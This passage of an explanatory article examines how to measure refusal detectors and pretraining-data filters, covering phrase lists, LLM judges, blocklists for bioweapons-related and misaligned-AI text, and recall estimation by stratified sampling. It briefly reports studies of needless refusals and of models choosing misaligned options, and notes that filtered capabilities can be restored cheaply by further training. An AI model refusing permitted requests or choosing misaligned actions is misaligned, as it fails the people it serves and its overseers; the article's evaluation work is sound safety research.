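| 4,400 answers to unsafe requests, half of them reworded, translated or encoded | 0.37 | WildGuard 0.61; GPT-4o 0.79; fine-tuned Mistral 0.81 |
| 401 answers to XSTest prompts | 0.80 | WildGuard 0.93 |
| 200 answers to requests for toxic proteins | 0.54 | Fine-tuned Mistral 0.80; GPT-4o 0.88 |
| 50 answers to harmful instructions | 0.36 | Llama safety model 0.72 |

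The kappas in the last row are calculated from the published accuracies. In every row, a model that reads the response beats the phrase list, but the gap varies widely.

### Why the scores differ

Differences in prevalence explain part of the contrast between these tests and OpenOrca. In Quan and colleagues' sample, 47% of responses were refusals, and the phrase list wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. With the same recall and rate of wrong flags, the list's precision would fall from 93% to about 16% in a corpus where 1.28% of rows belonged to the target class. WildGuard's precision drops similarly within a single study. Its published scores imply a precision of about 85% on Glass and Miron's human-labelled rows, more than half of which were noncompliant. Measured against the judge over the whole corpus, its precision was 19.5%.

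The definition of the target matters at least as much for phrase lists. On OpenOrca, Zou and colleagues' list wrongly flagged about 23,600 rows that the judge had unanimously passed. With the same number of wrong flags, its precision would have been about 56% instead of 12.6% if it had found 56% of the noncompliant rows, the share of refusals to design toxins that the HarmBench list found. Its precision was much lower because most noncompliant rows in OpenOrca contain no refusal phrase.

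A broad definition also hurt phrase matching in the test by Xie and colleagues, who count any response without substantial help as a refusal. Half of the responses were to requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or put into code, and models sometimes replied by repeating the request or writing nonsense. Both kinds of reply count as refusals under that definition, but a list of apologies will not match them. The definition may also have lowered WildGuard's score, which was 0.61, because a model trained to recognise refusals would not necessarily label nonsense as one.

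Response style matters because some models refuse in much the same words every time. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals to one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". A list containing only that phrase would have 96% recall on those refusals. The HarmBench list had to cover 32 models, several of which decline indirectly.

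Howard and colleagues built a separate phrase list for each of seven models. They began with existing lists and had WildGuard label thousands of each model's answers. They then added opening phrases from refusals the existing lists had missed, but only if at least 98% of the answers matching a phrase were refusals. They added 20 phrases for Gemma-4-E2B and only two for Qwen2.5.

The finished lists still missed 2.5% to 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model. Surprisingly, the worst result was for Qwen2.5. Its refusals must have been more varied on the other two sets of prompts, which included many harmless ones. Across the seven models, most of the missed refusals opened with a deflection, an objection or unlisted wording, and only 4.3% began as if the model were going to comply. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three models, including WildGuard, so some of these misses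 could be errors in the labels. Even so, a list that works on a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests may work much worse on its other refusals.

A detector's score can also depend on which responses are used to test it. Joad and colleagues left out the 49 responses on which their annotators disagreed. When they included these, using the majority label, WildGuard's agreement with the labels fell from 96.3% to 89.5%. This implies that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49. Its advantage over phrase matching also depended on the annotator. Over all the responses, WildGuard agreed with one annotator 94.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for phrase matching. With another annotator, the figures were 88.0% and 87.6%.

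*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested a pair of LLM judges against one researcher's labels for 100 responses. The comparison left out the 11 responses on which the judges disagreed, and the judges matched the human label on 81 of the remaining 89. Leaving out the disagreements would raise the score, but the 100 responses were chosen mainly because a judge was likely to get them wrong, which would lower it. It's therefore hard to say whether the judges would do better or worse on a random sample.

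*DDOR* (2026), a study of needless refusals, sampled 200 responses that a small classifier had flagged as refusals and 200 that it had not. Three safety experts overruled six of the flags and none of the other labels, giving a kappa of 0.97. This is good evidence of the classifier's precision on similar responses, but much weaker evidence of its recall on a corpus where refusals are rare. If 1% of the unflagged responses were refusals, a sample of 200 would have a 13% chance of containing none, and at that rate the classifier would miss about half the refusals in a corpus where 2% of responses are refusals.

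### Answers that look like refusals

Judges have particular trouble with responses that sound like refusals and then give an answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, with answers on a numerical scale. The researchers searched the responses for refusal phrases and then had Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, decide which ones declined to give a number.

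Three people then checked 500 responses that this judge had called refusals. By majority vote, they found that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.976. The judge's precision was therefore about 73%, but its recall can't be calculated because the reviewers checked only responses it had labelled as refusals.

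Zahraei and colleagues found three common patterns among the errors:

- The model claimed to lack data and then gave a number anyway, as in "if I had to estimate, I would say 3".
- The prompt asked the model to answer as a resident of a particular country, and it answered as an AI assistant.
- The model said that it could not give personal opinions, then supplied the requested value as a hypothetical example.

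They regard these responses as somewhere between refusals and answers, which a yes/no label cannot express. Under Glass and Miron's codebook, though, the responses count as compliance, so a filter that deletes them is removing answers.

WildGuard makes similar mistakes. Joad and colleagues give examples that it labelled as refusals but on which their annotators were divided. In one, the user asks where to take a friend for dinner, and the response is a question about what kind of food the friend likes. In another, the user wants to get rid of bed bugs, and the response starts with a disclaimer that an AI can't give specific advice on pest control, then offers general information. WildGuard matched the annotators' majority label on only about a third of the disputed responses, which suggests a consistent bias towards labelling unclear responses as refusals, although Joad and colleagues describe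 the examples as ambiguous cases rather than systematic errors.

Both judges in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tended to overreport refusals. In seven of their eight errors, they reported a refusal or a partial refusal where the human had found compliance. LongCat made the opposite error on OpenOrca's contested rows, where it mostly missed noncompliance. Both patterns could arise from giving too much weight to wording that sounds like a refusal, which would lead a judge to flag answers that come with disclaimers and miss plain statements that an answer is unavailable.

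Judges can do better when researchers define the categories precisely. Li and colleagues distinguished explicit noncompliance, where the model says that it is declining, from implicit noncompliance, where it just fails to do what the user asked. On 100 responses, their judge's labels for whether the model complied agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.86. On the 77 noncompliant responses, the kappa for explicit versus implicit noncompliance was 0.88. However, all of the requests were harmful, whereas harmless questions and unanswerable reading tasks make up much of an instruction-tuning dataset.

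Errors of this kind can distort a comparison between models. Zahraei and colleagues wrote rules for spotting mislabelled refusals, checked them against the human reviews and applied them to all 218,901 responses that their judge had called refusals. The rules marked 36.5% of these as probably not refusals. They then recalculated how much more often models refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Averaged over the 26 models, the difference fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. For FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model that tends to write long, hedged answers, it fell from 20.5 points to 1.9. A filter that makes the same mistake on a dataset with answers from several models could delete far more good answers from a wordy model than from a terse one. An average precision for the whole dataset would hide this, so it's worth checking a sample from each model separately.

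## Blocklists and classifiers for harmful content in pretraining data

Developers can test a filter for pretraining data by training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. Comparing the two models shows whether the filter made a difference, but not how many harmful pages it missed or how many harmless ones it deleted. Developers also often publish precision and recall figures, but they usually measure these on documents quite unlike the web pages the filter removed.

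### Thresholds and F-beta

The table shows three possible thresholds for an imaginary classifier that scores each of 10,000 pages between 0 and 1. Of these pages, 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 85 | 50% | 85% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
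| 0.1 | 97 | 388 | 20% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 catches 37 more harmful pages but wrongly flags 368 more harmless ones. A precision-recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting precision against recall at every threshold. A classifier whose curve is above another's at every level of recall is the better filter, whatever threshold the builder wants. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much recall the builder needs.

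The last three columns combine precision, P, and recall, R, into a single number called F-beta:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The Fβ score weights precision and recall equally when β is 1. A larger β gives recall more weight, so one missed page counts as much as β² wrong flags, or four under F2. In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.9, F2 at 0.5 and F5 at 0.1, so the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 for most of their experiments because they wanted to weight the two errors equally. Equal weighting would be an odd choice for a filter meant to keep weapons knowledge out of a model, where a missed page is likely to be worse than a wrong flag.

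### Filters in series

A pipeline can run a filter that uses little compute on every page, run a second filter that uses more compute on the flagged pages, and remove only the pages that both flag. Suppose a blocklist flags 98 of the 100 harmful pages and 1,000 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9%. A classifier checks these 1,098 pages and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The pipeline removes 88 harmful pages and 50 harmless ones, so precision rises to 64% while recall falls from 98% to 88%.

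The pipeline's recall is R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub>, where R<sub>1</sub> is the first filter's recall and R<sub>2</sub> is the second filter's recall on the harmful pages that reach it. The second filter can't raise the pipeline's recall, because it receives only the pages that the first one flagged. It raises precision only if it confirms a larger share of the harmful pages it receives than of the harmless ones. Otherwise, the pipeline loses recall without gaining precision.

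A pipeline can run two filters in parallel and remove any page that either one flags. This raises recall and usually lowers precision.

### A blocklist for bioweapons-related biology

O'Brien and colleagues targeted biology that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. To build their blocklist, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract terms from 15,231 research papers that experts had labelled as containing such knowledge. They then prompted the model to judge whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They also compared the labelled papers with general biology papers, and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the labelled papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the blocklist flagged any page containing two or more of them.

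On held-out papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%. The second recall figure may not be evidence that the list also works on web text. Readers can check this by working out the underlying counts from these percentages and the published size of each part of the test set.

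| Test documents | Number | Flagged by the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Target papers and rewritten versions | 9,782 | 9,588 |
| Other papers and rewritten versions | 12,884 | 6,864 |
| Web pages labelled as target | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| Web pages labelled as other | 6,637 | 6,637 |

The first two rows give the original scores. Adding the last two gives 10,615 correct flags out of 10,809 target documents (98.2% recall) and 24,116 flags in total (44.0% precision). The published figures therefore fit the assumption that the blocklist had flagged every added web page. This is expected, because O'Brien and colleagues asked Llama to label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Target pages that the blocklist had missed could not enter the sample, so recall on the web pages had to be 100%.

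The test on papers is more informative, because none of the blocklist's terms came from the test papers. Still, 7,338 of the 9,782 target documents were articles, lectures or exams that a language model had rewritten from papers. The model was instructed to keep all technical terminology in the articles and lectures, which makes them easy to find with a list of technical terms. The blocklist's recall on informally written web pages remains unknown.

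The web pages provide a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision. Across the training, validation and test sets, Llama labelled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged pages as target documents, or 11.4%. If that share holds for the whole corpus, nearly nine in ten of the roughly 34.5 million pretraining documents flagged by the blocklist were not target documents. Llama's labels contain errors too, but it was prompted to label borderline texts as target documents, which would tend to make the precision estimate too high.

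The second stage was a small classifier, ModernBERT, trained partly on Llama's labels. It split long documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues mainly used a threshold of 0.0105, chosen because it removed about 5% of the data for annealing, a final stage of training on higher-quality text. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of that data. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 2.02% of the annealing data and 0.94% of the pretraining data. That 0.94% is about a ninth of what the blocklist flagged, close to the share that Llama had labelled as target documents.

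With the classifier's lower threshold, the filter removed many documents that it obviously should have kept. Random samples of removed documents included a news story about oil prices during the COVID pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The blocklist's comparison with biology papers may partly explain why the pandemic stories were removed, since a term that is rare in most biology papers can be common in the news. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates and that they never measured the filters' accuracy on the real corpus.

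### What the blocklist did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered in different ways. They tested each one on questions about the target knowledge, first as multiple choice and then without showing the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Target knowledge, options shown | Target knowledge, options hidden | General score |
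|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed much of the target knowledge, with only small differences between them. Adding the classifier seems to have raised the general score, but most of the rise comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each row represents a single trained model, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

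O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that the near-random scores show that recall was high enough, but the scores don't show that it was close to 98%. A model of this size may learn little from the rare pages that the filter misses, so a filter with lower recall might have produced the same scores. The test also favours the filter, because the labelled papers include some that the question writers used as sources. Knowledge found mainly in other kinds of text could have survived without affecting the scores.

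The general tests also measure false positives only partially. In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that deleting about 10% of the data did so little harm that they now consider underfiltering a more common concern than overfiltering. However, they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because these subjects overlap with the target, and a filter like this is most likely to damage legitimate knowledge of those subjects.

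### A blocklist for writing about misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues studied whether reading about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. Their blocklist has 685 terms and two rules. The first rule flags any page that contains one of 221 terms, such as the name of an AI company, the name of a fictional killer computer, or a technical term like "large language model". The second flags any page that mentions an intelligent machine or similar entity and also contains a negative word such as "dangerous" anywhere. The second rule produced most of the flags, and general AI terminology produced the next most. The most common individual keywords were technical terms such as "machine learning".

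The second rule doesn't check whether the negative word describes the machine. A robot vacuum review would match if it warned that a loose cable is dangerous. The list of suspicious nouns also includes "goals", so a report on robot football would probably match too. "Transformers" was among the most frequent keywords, and some of those pages may have been about toys or electrical equipment instead of neural networks. Tice and colleagues accepted such errors because they wanted high recall, and they consider the list unsuitable for training a production model.

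One blocklist was built using 529 labelled documents, including 230 about misaligned AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The goal was to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the pretraining data. The finished list caught all 230 and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

The 100% recall on those documents is in-sample, meaning that the builders had also used them to design the filter. Anyone can reach 100% this way by adding a distinctive word from each missed document to the list. The result shows that the list catches the documents it was designed to catch, but recall on new documents will usually be lower. To estimate that, Tice and colleagues would have had to set aside some labelled documents until the list was finished, and even then a test on 230 documents would have a margin of error.

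The choice of documents is another problem, because many came from web pages containing science-fiction terms or from collections of writing about AI safety, where the usual vocabulary is common. If a short story about a treacherous household machine never used words like "robot" or "AI", it would be hard for the blocklist to catch and also hard to find when assembling the labelled set.

#### What the experiment can show about misalignment text

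Filtering the training data reduced how often the model chose the misaligned option from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on a second set of questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. The filter therefore removed something that affected the model's choices. But it removed neutral and positive writing about AI as well as negative writing, along with an unknown number of irrelevant pages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each.

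Poorer understanding of the questions seems unlikely to fully explain the filtered model's result, because each question had two options and a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one about half the time. The filtered model could still have chosen differently because it had read little about AI of any kind, or because of the text that replaced the deleted pages. Tice and colleagues replaced those pages by repeating retained documents, so only 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens were unique.

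Their other experiments tested misalignment text more directly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, about 1% of the total, raised the rate of misaligned choices on the first set of questions from 45% to 51%. The documents described situations like those in the questions. The rate stayed at 40% on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After both models received the same further training as assistants, the one trained on the extra misalignment documents chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered one.

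These results are good evidence that writing about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI, but much weaker evidence that removing only the negative writing would help. A better test would compare three models, removing negative writing about AI from the first model's training data, an equal amount of neutral writing about AI from the second's, and unrelated pages from the third's. The filters for negative and neutral writing would need high precision, because otherwise their deletions would overlap and the comparison would not isolate the effect of removing negative writing.

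### A classifier with the best score and the worst results

A filter can also do well in a proper test and then fail on the real corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several tools, including a small language model trained on labelled examples and a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content.

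The researchers had no labelled documents for the test, so they generated some with Claude. For the harmless documents, Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful ones, a version without the usual safety training answered questions from a test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, while the trained classifier scored 0.94.

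Running the prompted classifier on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used the trained classifier for the main search and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. The two-step filter did not reduce the trained models' weapons-related knowledge, and their scores rose slightly, although the prompted classifier's higher F1 suggested it would remove false positives and keep most of the correct flags. They chose the trained classifier alone because it worked better.

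The small rise may be noise, or an effect of the pages that replaced the deleted ones. The failure to reduce knowledge is easier to explain, because a second stage can only put pages back into the dataset, and the prompted classifier probably put back many that mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, a problem known as distribution shift. A filter's error rates can change a great deal between kinds of text, even if its code and threshold stay the same.

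The synthetic test was probably too easy. Its harmful and harmless documents came from different sets of questions, and each document was a focused answer to one question. A web page, by contrast, might mention a dangerous substance only in passing, or contain one useful paragraph in the middle of a long history article. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their definition of harm was too subtle to express in a simple prompt, whereas the trained classifier could learn it from examples.

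This is a problem of criterion validity, which depends on the standard as much as on the filter. An F1 of 0.96 shows close agreement with the labels on the synthetic answers but is weak evidence of agreement with careful labels on web pages, because nobody had made any. Having people label a random sample of the pages flagged by the first classifier, before the second classifier saw them, could have revealed the problem without the need to train a model. Chen and colleagues did review some flagged pages by hand and found that they matched the target, which is evidence of precision but not of recall.

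The filter that Chen and colleagues chose had a modest effect. On a test of weapons-related knowledge where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction in knowledge, because the models lost 2.9 of their 8.7 percentage points above chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. They chose the filter's threshold after trying a range on the same tests, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new tests.

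They also ran the trained classifier in parallel with a string search for names associated with these weapons. This did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the pages that the search would have found.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Every filter described so far deletes whole documents. If one paragraph of a long page contains the target, deleting the page also loses the rest of it, just as deleting an answer for one moralizing sentence loses the rest of the answer. Rathi and Radford tried removing only the relevant words and phrases. They targeted medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

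To label every token, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They identified 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that the whole of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

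The researchers either hid the flagged tokens from the model during training or left them in the input but did not train the model to predict them. To compare token filtering with document filtering, they varied the thresholds so that each method removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained on token-filtered data remained better at biology than models trained on document-filtered data. When the tokens were hidden, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

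Choosing between the two classifiers by F1 would have led to the wrong method. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on test pages and the token classifier had 0.89, but these scores are not comparable because deciding whether a page is about medicine is easier than deciding it for each token. Filtering with a document classifier can also discard a lot of useful text even when the classifier is right about almost every page, since a correctly flagged page may be mostly harmless.

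#### How much wrong labels matter

Rathi and Radford also tested what happens when the classifier gets worse. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. They randomly reversed some of its decisions to simulate higher error rates, then trained models on the resulting data. If the classifier is right with probability a and each decision is reversed with probability r, the new error rate is:

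error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When a is 0.89, reversing one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

When text and computing power are plentiful, lowering the threshold may compensate for a poor classifier by raising recall, though it also lowers precision. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and a large part of everything else, but a big enough model can learn most non-medical subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this approach works better as models grow, although aggressive filtering still reduced performance on all subjects.

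They also trained large classifiers on labels from a much smaller one. The large token classifiers became more accurate than the small classifier, while the large document classifiers became less accurate. One likely reason is that a document contains many tokens, so isolated labelling mistakes tend to cancel out during training. In another test, they gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, and the resulting token filters were only slightly worse. Developers who can get only document labels may therefore still be able to filter tokens.

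Random reversals can understate the effect of real classifier errors because they spread mistakes across every medical topic. A real classifier might consistently miss an entire topic, and a model could then learn that topic well despite a low overall error rate. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training a model to perform worse on medical text, leaves the effect of such missed topics as an open question. It also warns that using the same classifier to select training data and define test data can hide the problem, because the classifier may miss the same topics in both.

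Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, while their goal is to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine. Some medical text may teach the model very little, and some text that never mentions medicine may help a lot. Even a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would not solve this problem, so they suggest that future filters might select text by its measured influence on the model.

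### Recall or precision

For dangerous knowledge, high recall matters most. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can often accept the resulting false positives, at least if the model is fairly small and general benchmarks capture most of what it loses. Filtering also seems to become more effective with scale. Rathi and Radford found this for text, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found it for models trained on protein sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), mainly because unfiltered models gained more from scale in the target area than filtered ones did.

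The protein study is also a useful test of how much good filtering can achieve, because databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues could remove viral proteins by their recorded source, along with close relatives from other organisms, instead of relying on a list or classifier score. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but performed almost the same on other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored its performance, and the computing time cost at most about $80. A pretraining filter with high recall therefore does not prevent someone who has the model, the removed data and some technical skill from restoring the capability.

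For text, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computation. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match the unfiltered model on that kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and note that the collection of papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to build. Their argument is stronger for knowledge that is hard to find than for a subject with thousands of freely available papers.

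Low precision may also be more damaging for larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filters meant to remove low-quality web text and found that larger models increasingly did better with the unfiltered data. Harm filters have a different purpose, but a large model might still have learned something from the pages they delete by mistake. With slur lists, such as the one in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, it also matters whose writing they wrongly flag.

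Precision is more important when filtering aims to change a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, because the model has to recognise what it should decline. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The model trained with flagged tokens hidden refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained on document-filtered data refused other requests almost as often as health questions. Precise filtering may therefore preserve distinctions that a model needs later, but health questions are easy to recognise, and results for toxicity could differ.

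Researchers most need a precise filter when they want to identify the effect of a particular kind of text. Tice and colleagues' broad blocklist was adequate for testing whether discussion of AI matters, but testing the effect of misalignment stories would require a filter that removes those stories and keeps other writing about AI.

A developer can also use different filters at different stages. For one of their best models, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist on the pretraining text, where there were plenty of other pages, and added the classifier for the annealing data, which contained many more scientific papers. They replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

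## Estimating what a filter missed

A builder can estimate a filter's precision by reading a random sample of flagged rows. If 240 of 300 are refusals, precision is about 80%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. That sample can't be used to estimate recall, because the refusals the filter missed are all among the retained rows. The retained rows usually make up most of the dataset and few of them are refusals, so finding more than a handful takes a lot of reading.

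### Sampling flagged and retained rows

The usual solution is to treat the flagged and retained rows as separate groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each. American courts have ordered this for companies that search their own files for evidence. Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* covers companies that use software to skip documents unlikely to be relevant. Each company had to draw 500 documents from those it had identified as relevant, 500 from those its reviewers had rejected, and 2,000 from those the software had excluded unread. It then had to mix the 3,000 and have a lawyer who knew the case label them without knowing which group each came from.

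Blind labelling matters because expectations affect judgement. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites several experiments in which even the order of the documents influenced reviewers. A coder who knows a filter retained a row will expect an ordinary answer and may skim past a polite deflection.

The next step is to scale each sample up to the size of its stratum:

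caught = flagged rows × share of the flagged sample in the target class

missed = retained rows × share of the retained sample in the target class

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

### Recall on OpenOrca

Glass and Miron's human labels for OpenOrca are enough for this calculation, which counts a row as flagged if all five judge passes called it noncompliant and as retained if none did. It excludes the contested rows, where the passes disagreed.

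| | Rows in corpus | Rows labelled | Noncompliant in sample | Corpus rows per labelled row | Estimated noncompliant rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 54,004 | 150 | 130 | 360 | 46,800 |
| **Retained** | 4,011,762 | 150 | 4 | 26,745 | 107,000 |

Recall is therefore 46,800 / (46,800 + 107,000), or 30.4%. Without the weights, the same labels give 130 / 134, or 97.0%. The unweighted figure is higher because half the rows in the sample were flagged, compared with one in 75 in these two strata of the corpus.

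The recall estimate is very uncertain because each miss in the sample represents 26,745 rows. A fifth miss would have lowered estimated recall to 26%, and finding only three would have raised it to 37%. The 95% confidence interval for 4 misses out of 150 runs from about 1.0% to 6.7%, which implies between 42,000 and 267,000 missed rows and a recall between 15% and 53%. Uncertainty about the flagged rows widens the recall interval by only about one percentage point at each end, so labelling more flagged rows would barely narrow it.

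Glass and Miron consider four rows too few to draw implications from, and they don't estimate how complete their noncompliance label is. But if the human labels are right, the interval implies that the judge's unanimous label probably misses nearly half of the noncompliance in these rows, or more.

A larger sample of retained rows would narrow the range. The table shows what to expect if the share of misses stayed at 2.67%.

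| Retained rows labelled | Misses found | Interval for the miss rate | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 1.0–6.7% | 15–53% |
| 600 | 16 | 1.6–4.3% | 21–41% |
| 2,500 | 67 | 2.1–3.4% | 26–36% |
| 10,000 | 267 | 2.4–3.0% | 28–33% |

Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many labels. Labelling 2,500 rows is reasonable for a dataset that many people will use, but rarer targets require far more. If explicit refusals make up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter catches half of them, only about one retained row in 2,000 is a miss. Finding 67 misses would then require labelling about 134,000 rows.

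Grossman and Cormack recommend calculating the confidence interval from the number of misses found, and warn against a popular rule that a sample of about 2,400 gives a margin of error of two percentage points. The rule is true but not much use when the target is rare. Two percentage points of OpenOrca's retained rows is 80,000 rows, which is most of the estimated number of misses.

#### The contested rows

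The 30.4% leaves out 168,157 rows on which the judge's five passes disagreed. Of the rows with one noncompliant vote, the human coders judged 55.3% to be noncompliant, and this share rose with the number of votes, to 91.9% at four. Therefore, at least 93,000 of the contested rows are probably noncompliant.

A builder who deletes only the unanimously flagged rows leaves all of these in the dataset, which reduces estimated recall to 19% or less. Deleting the contested rows as well would raise recall to about 57% or more, but could reduce precision from 87% to as little as 63%. These figures also depend on the four misses, but they show that how a builder treats uncertain rows can change recall as much as the choice of filter.

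### Why a balanced test set misleads

Many validation studies test equal numbers of flagged and retained responses and report unweighted results. In *DDOR*, for example, none of the 200 retained responses tested was a refusal, so the classifier's recall on the sample is 100% and its published F1 is 0.985.

Finding no misses in a sample does not show that the filter missed nothing. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of drawing 200 responses without a miss is (1 − m)<sup>200</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 1.5%, so a sample of 200 with no misses is reasonably compatible with any rate up to about 1.5%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

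The recall implied by a 1.5% miss rate depends on how much of the corpus the classifier flags. The table assumes a corpus of 100,000 rows and the 97% precision found in the sample.

| Share of rows flagged | Correct flags | Misses, at a rate of 1.5% | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,500 | 750 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,700 | 1,350 | 88% |
| 1% | 970 | 1,485 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,499 | 6% |

The test was adequate for *DDOR*, which uses the classifier on prompts chosen or written to provoke refusals. The models refused 38–77% of the test prompts that *DDOR* generated. But the classifier's F1 of 0.985 does not rule out that it would miss most of the refusals in a general instruction dataset.

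### How lawyers and social scientists met the problem

Lawyers have long had to find a few relevant documents in a large collection, and they have often overestimated how many of those documents their keyword searches found. The best-known evidence comes from Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which examined how a company defending a lawsuit used STAIRS, IBM's search system, to search nearly 40,000 documents. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned these into searches, revising each one until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

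For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. One search had a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.8%, so every document the lawyer saw was relevant, but the search missed 97% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron attributed the low recall to the assumption that searchers can predict the words in the documents they need. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the searches, mean recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

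Relevant documents made up less than 2% of the collection for most requests, so a random sample of the unretrieved documents would have contained very few. Blair and Maron instead sampled parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge these samples without knowing where they came from. They did not count relevant documents elsewhere, so their 20% recall estimate is an upper limit.

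Such studies are expensive. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) put the cost of repeating the study at more than $500,000, and noted that IBM had claimed 80–90% recall from internal tests. The computer scientist Gerard Salton called the study's 20% recall typical of working search systems, and even good. Later results partly support him. Grossman and Cormack cite government-run tests in which keyword searches found an average of 57% of relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. In another experiment they cite, most searchers thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

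These results don't predict the recall of a phrase list for refusals. Refusals by a single known model can be so formulaic that one phrase finds nearly all of them, whereas people can describe a late train or a faulty part in countless ways. Noncompliance and moralizing are closer comparisons because they also have no fixed wording. Whatever the behaviour, a builder who reads only the flagged rows, like Blair and Maron's lawyers, can't tell how much the filter missed.

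#### Elusion tests

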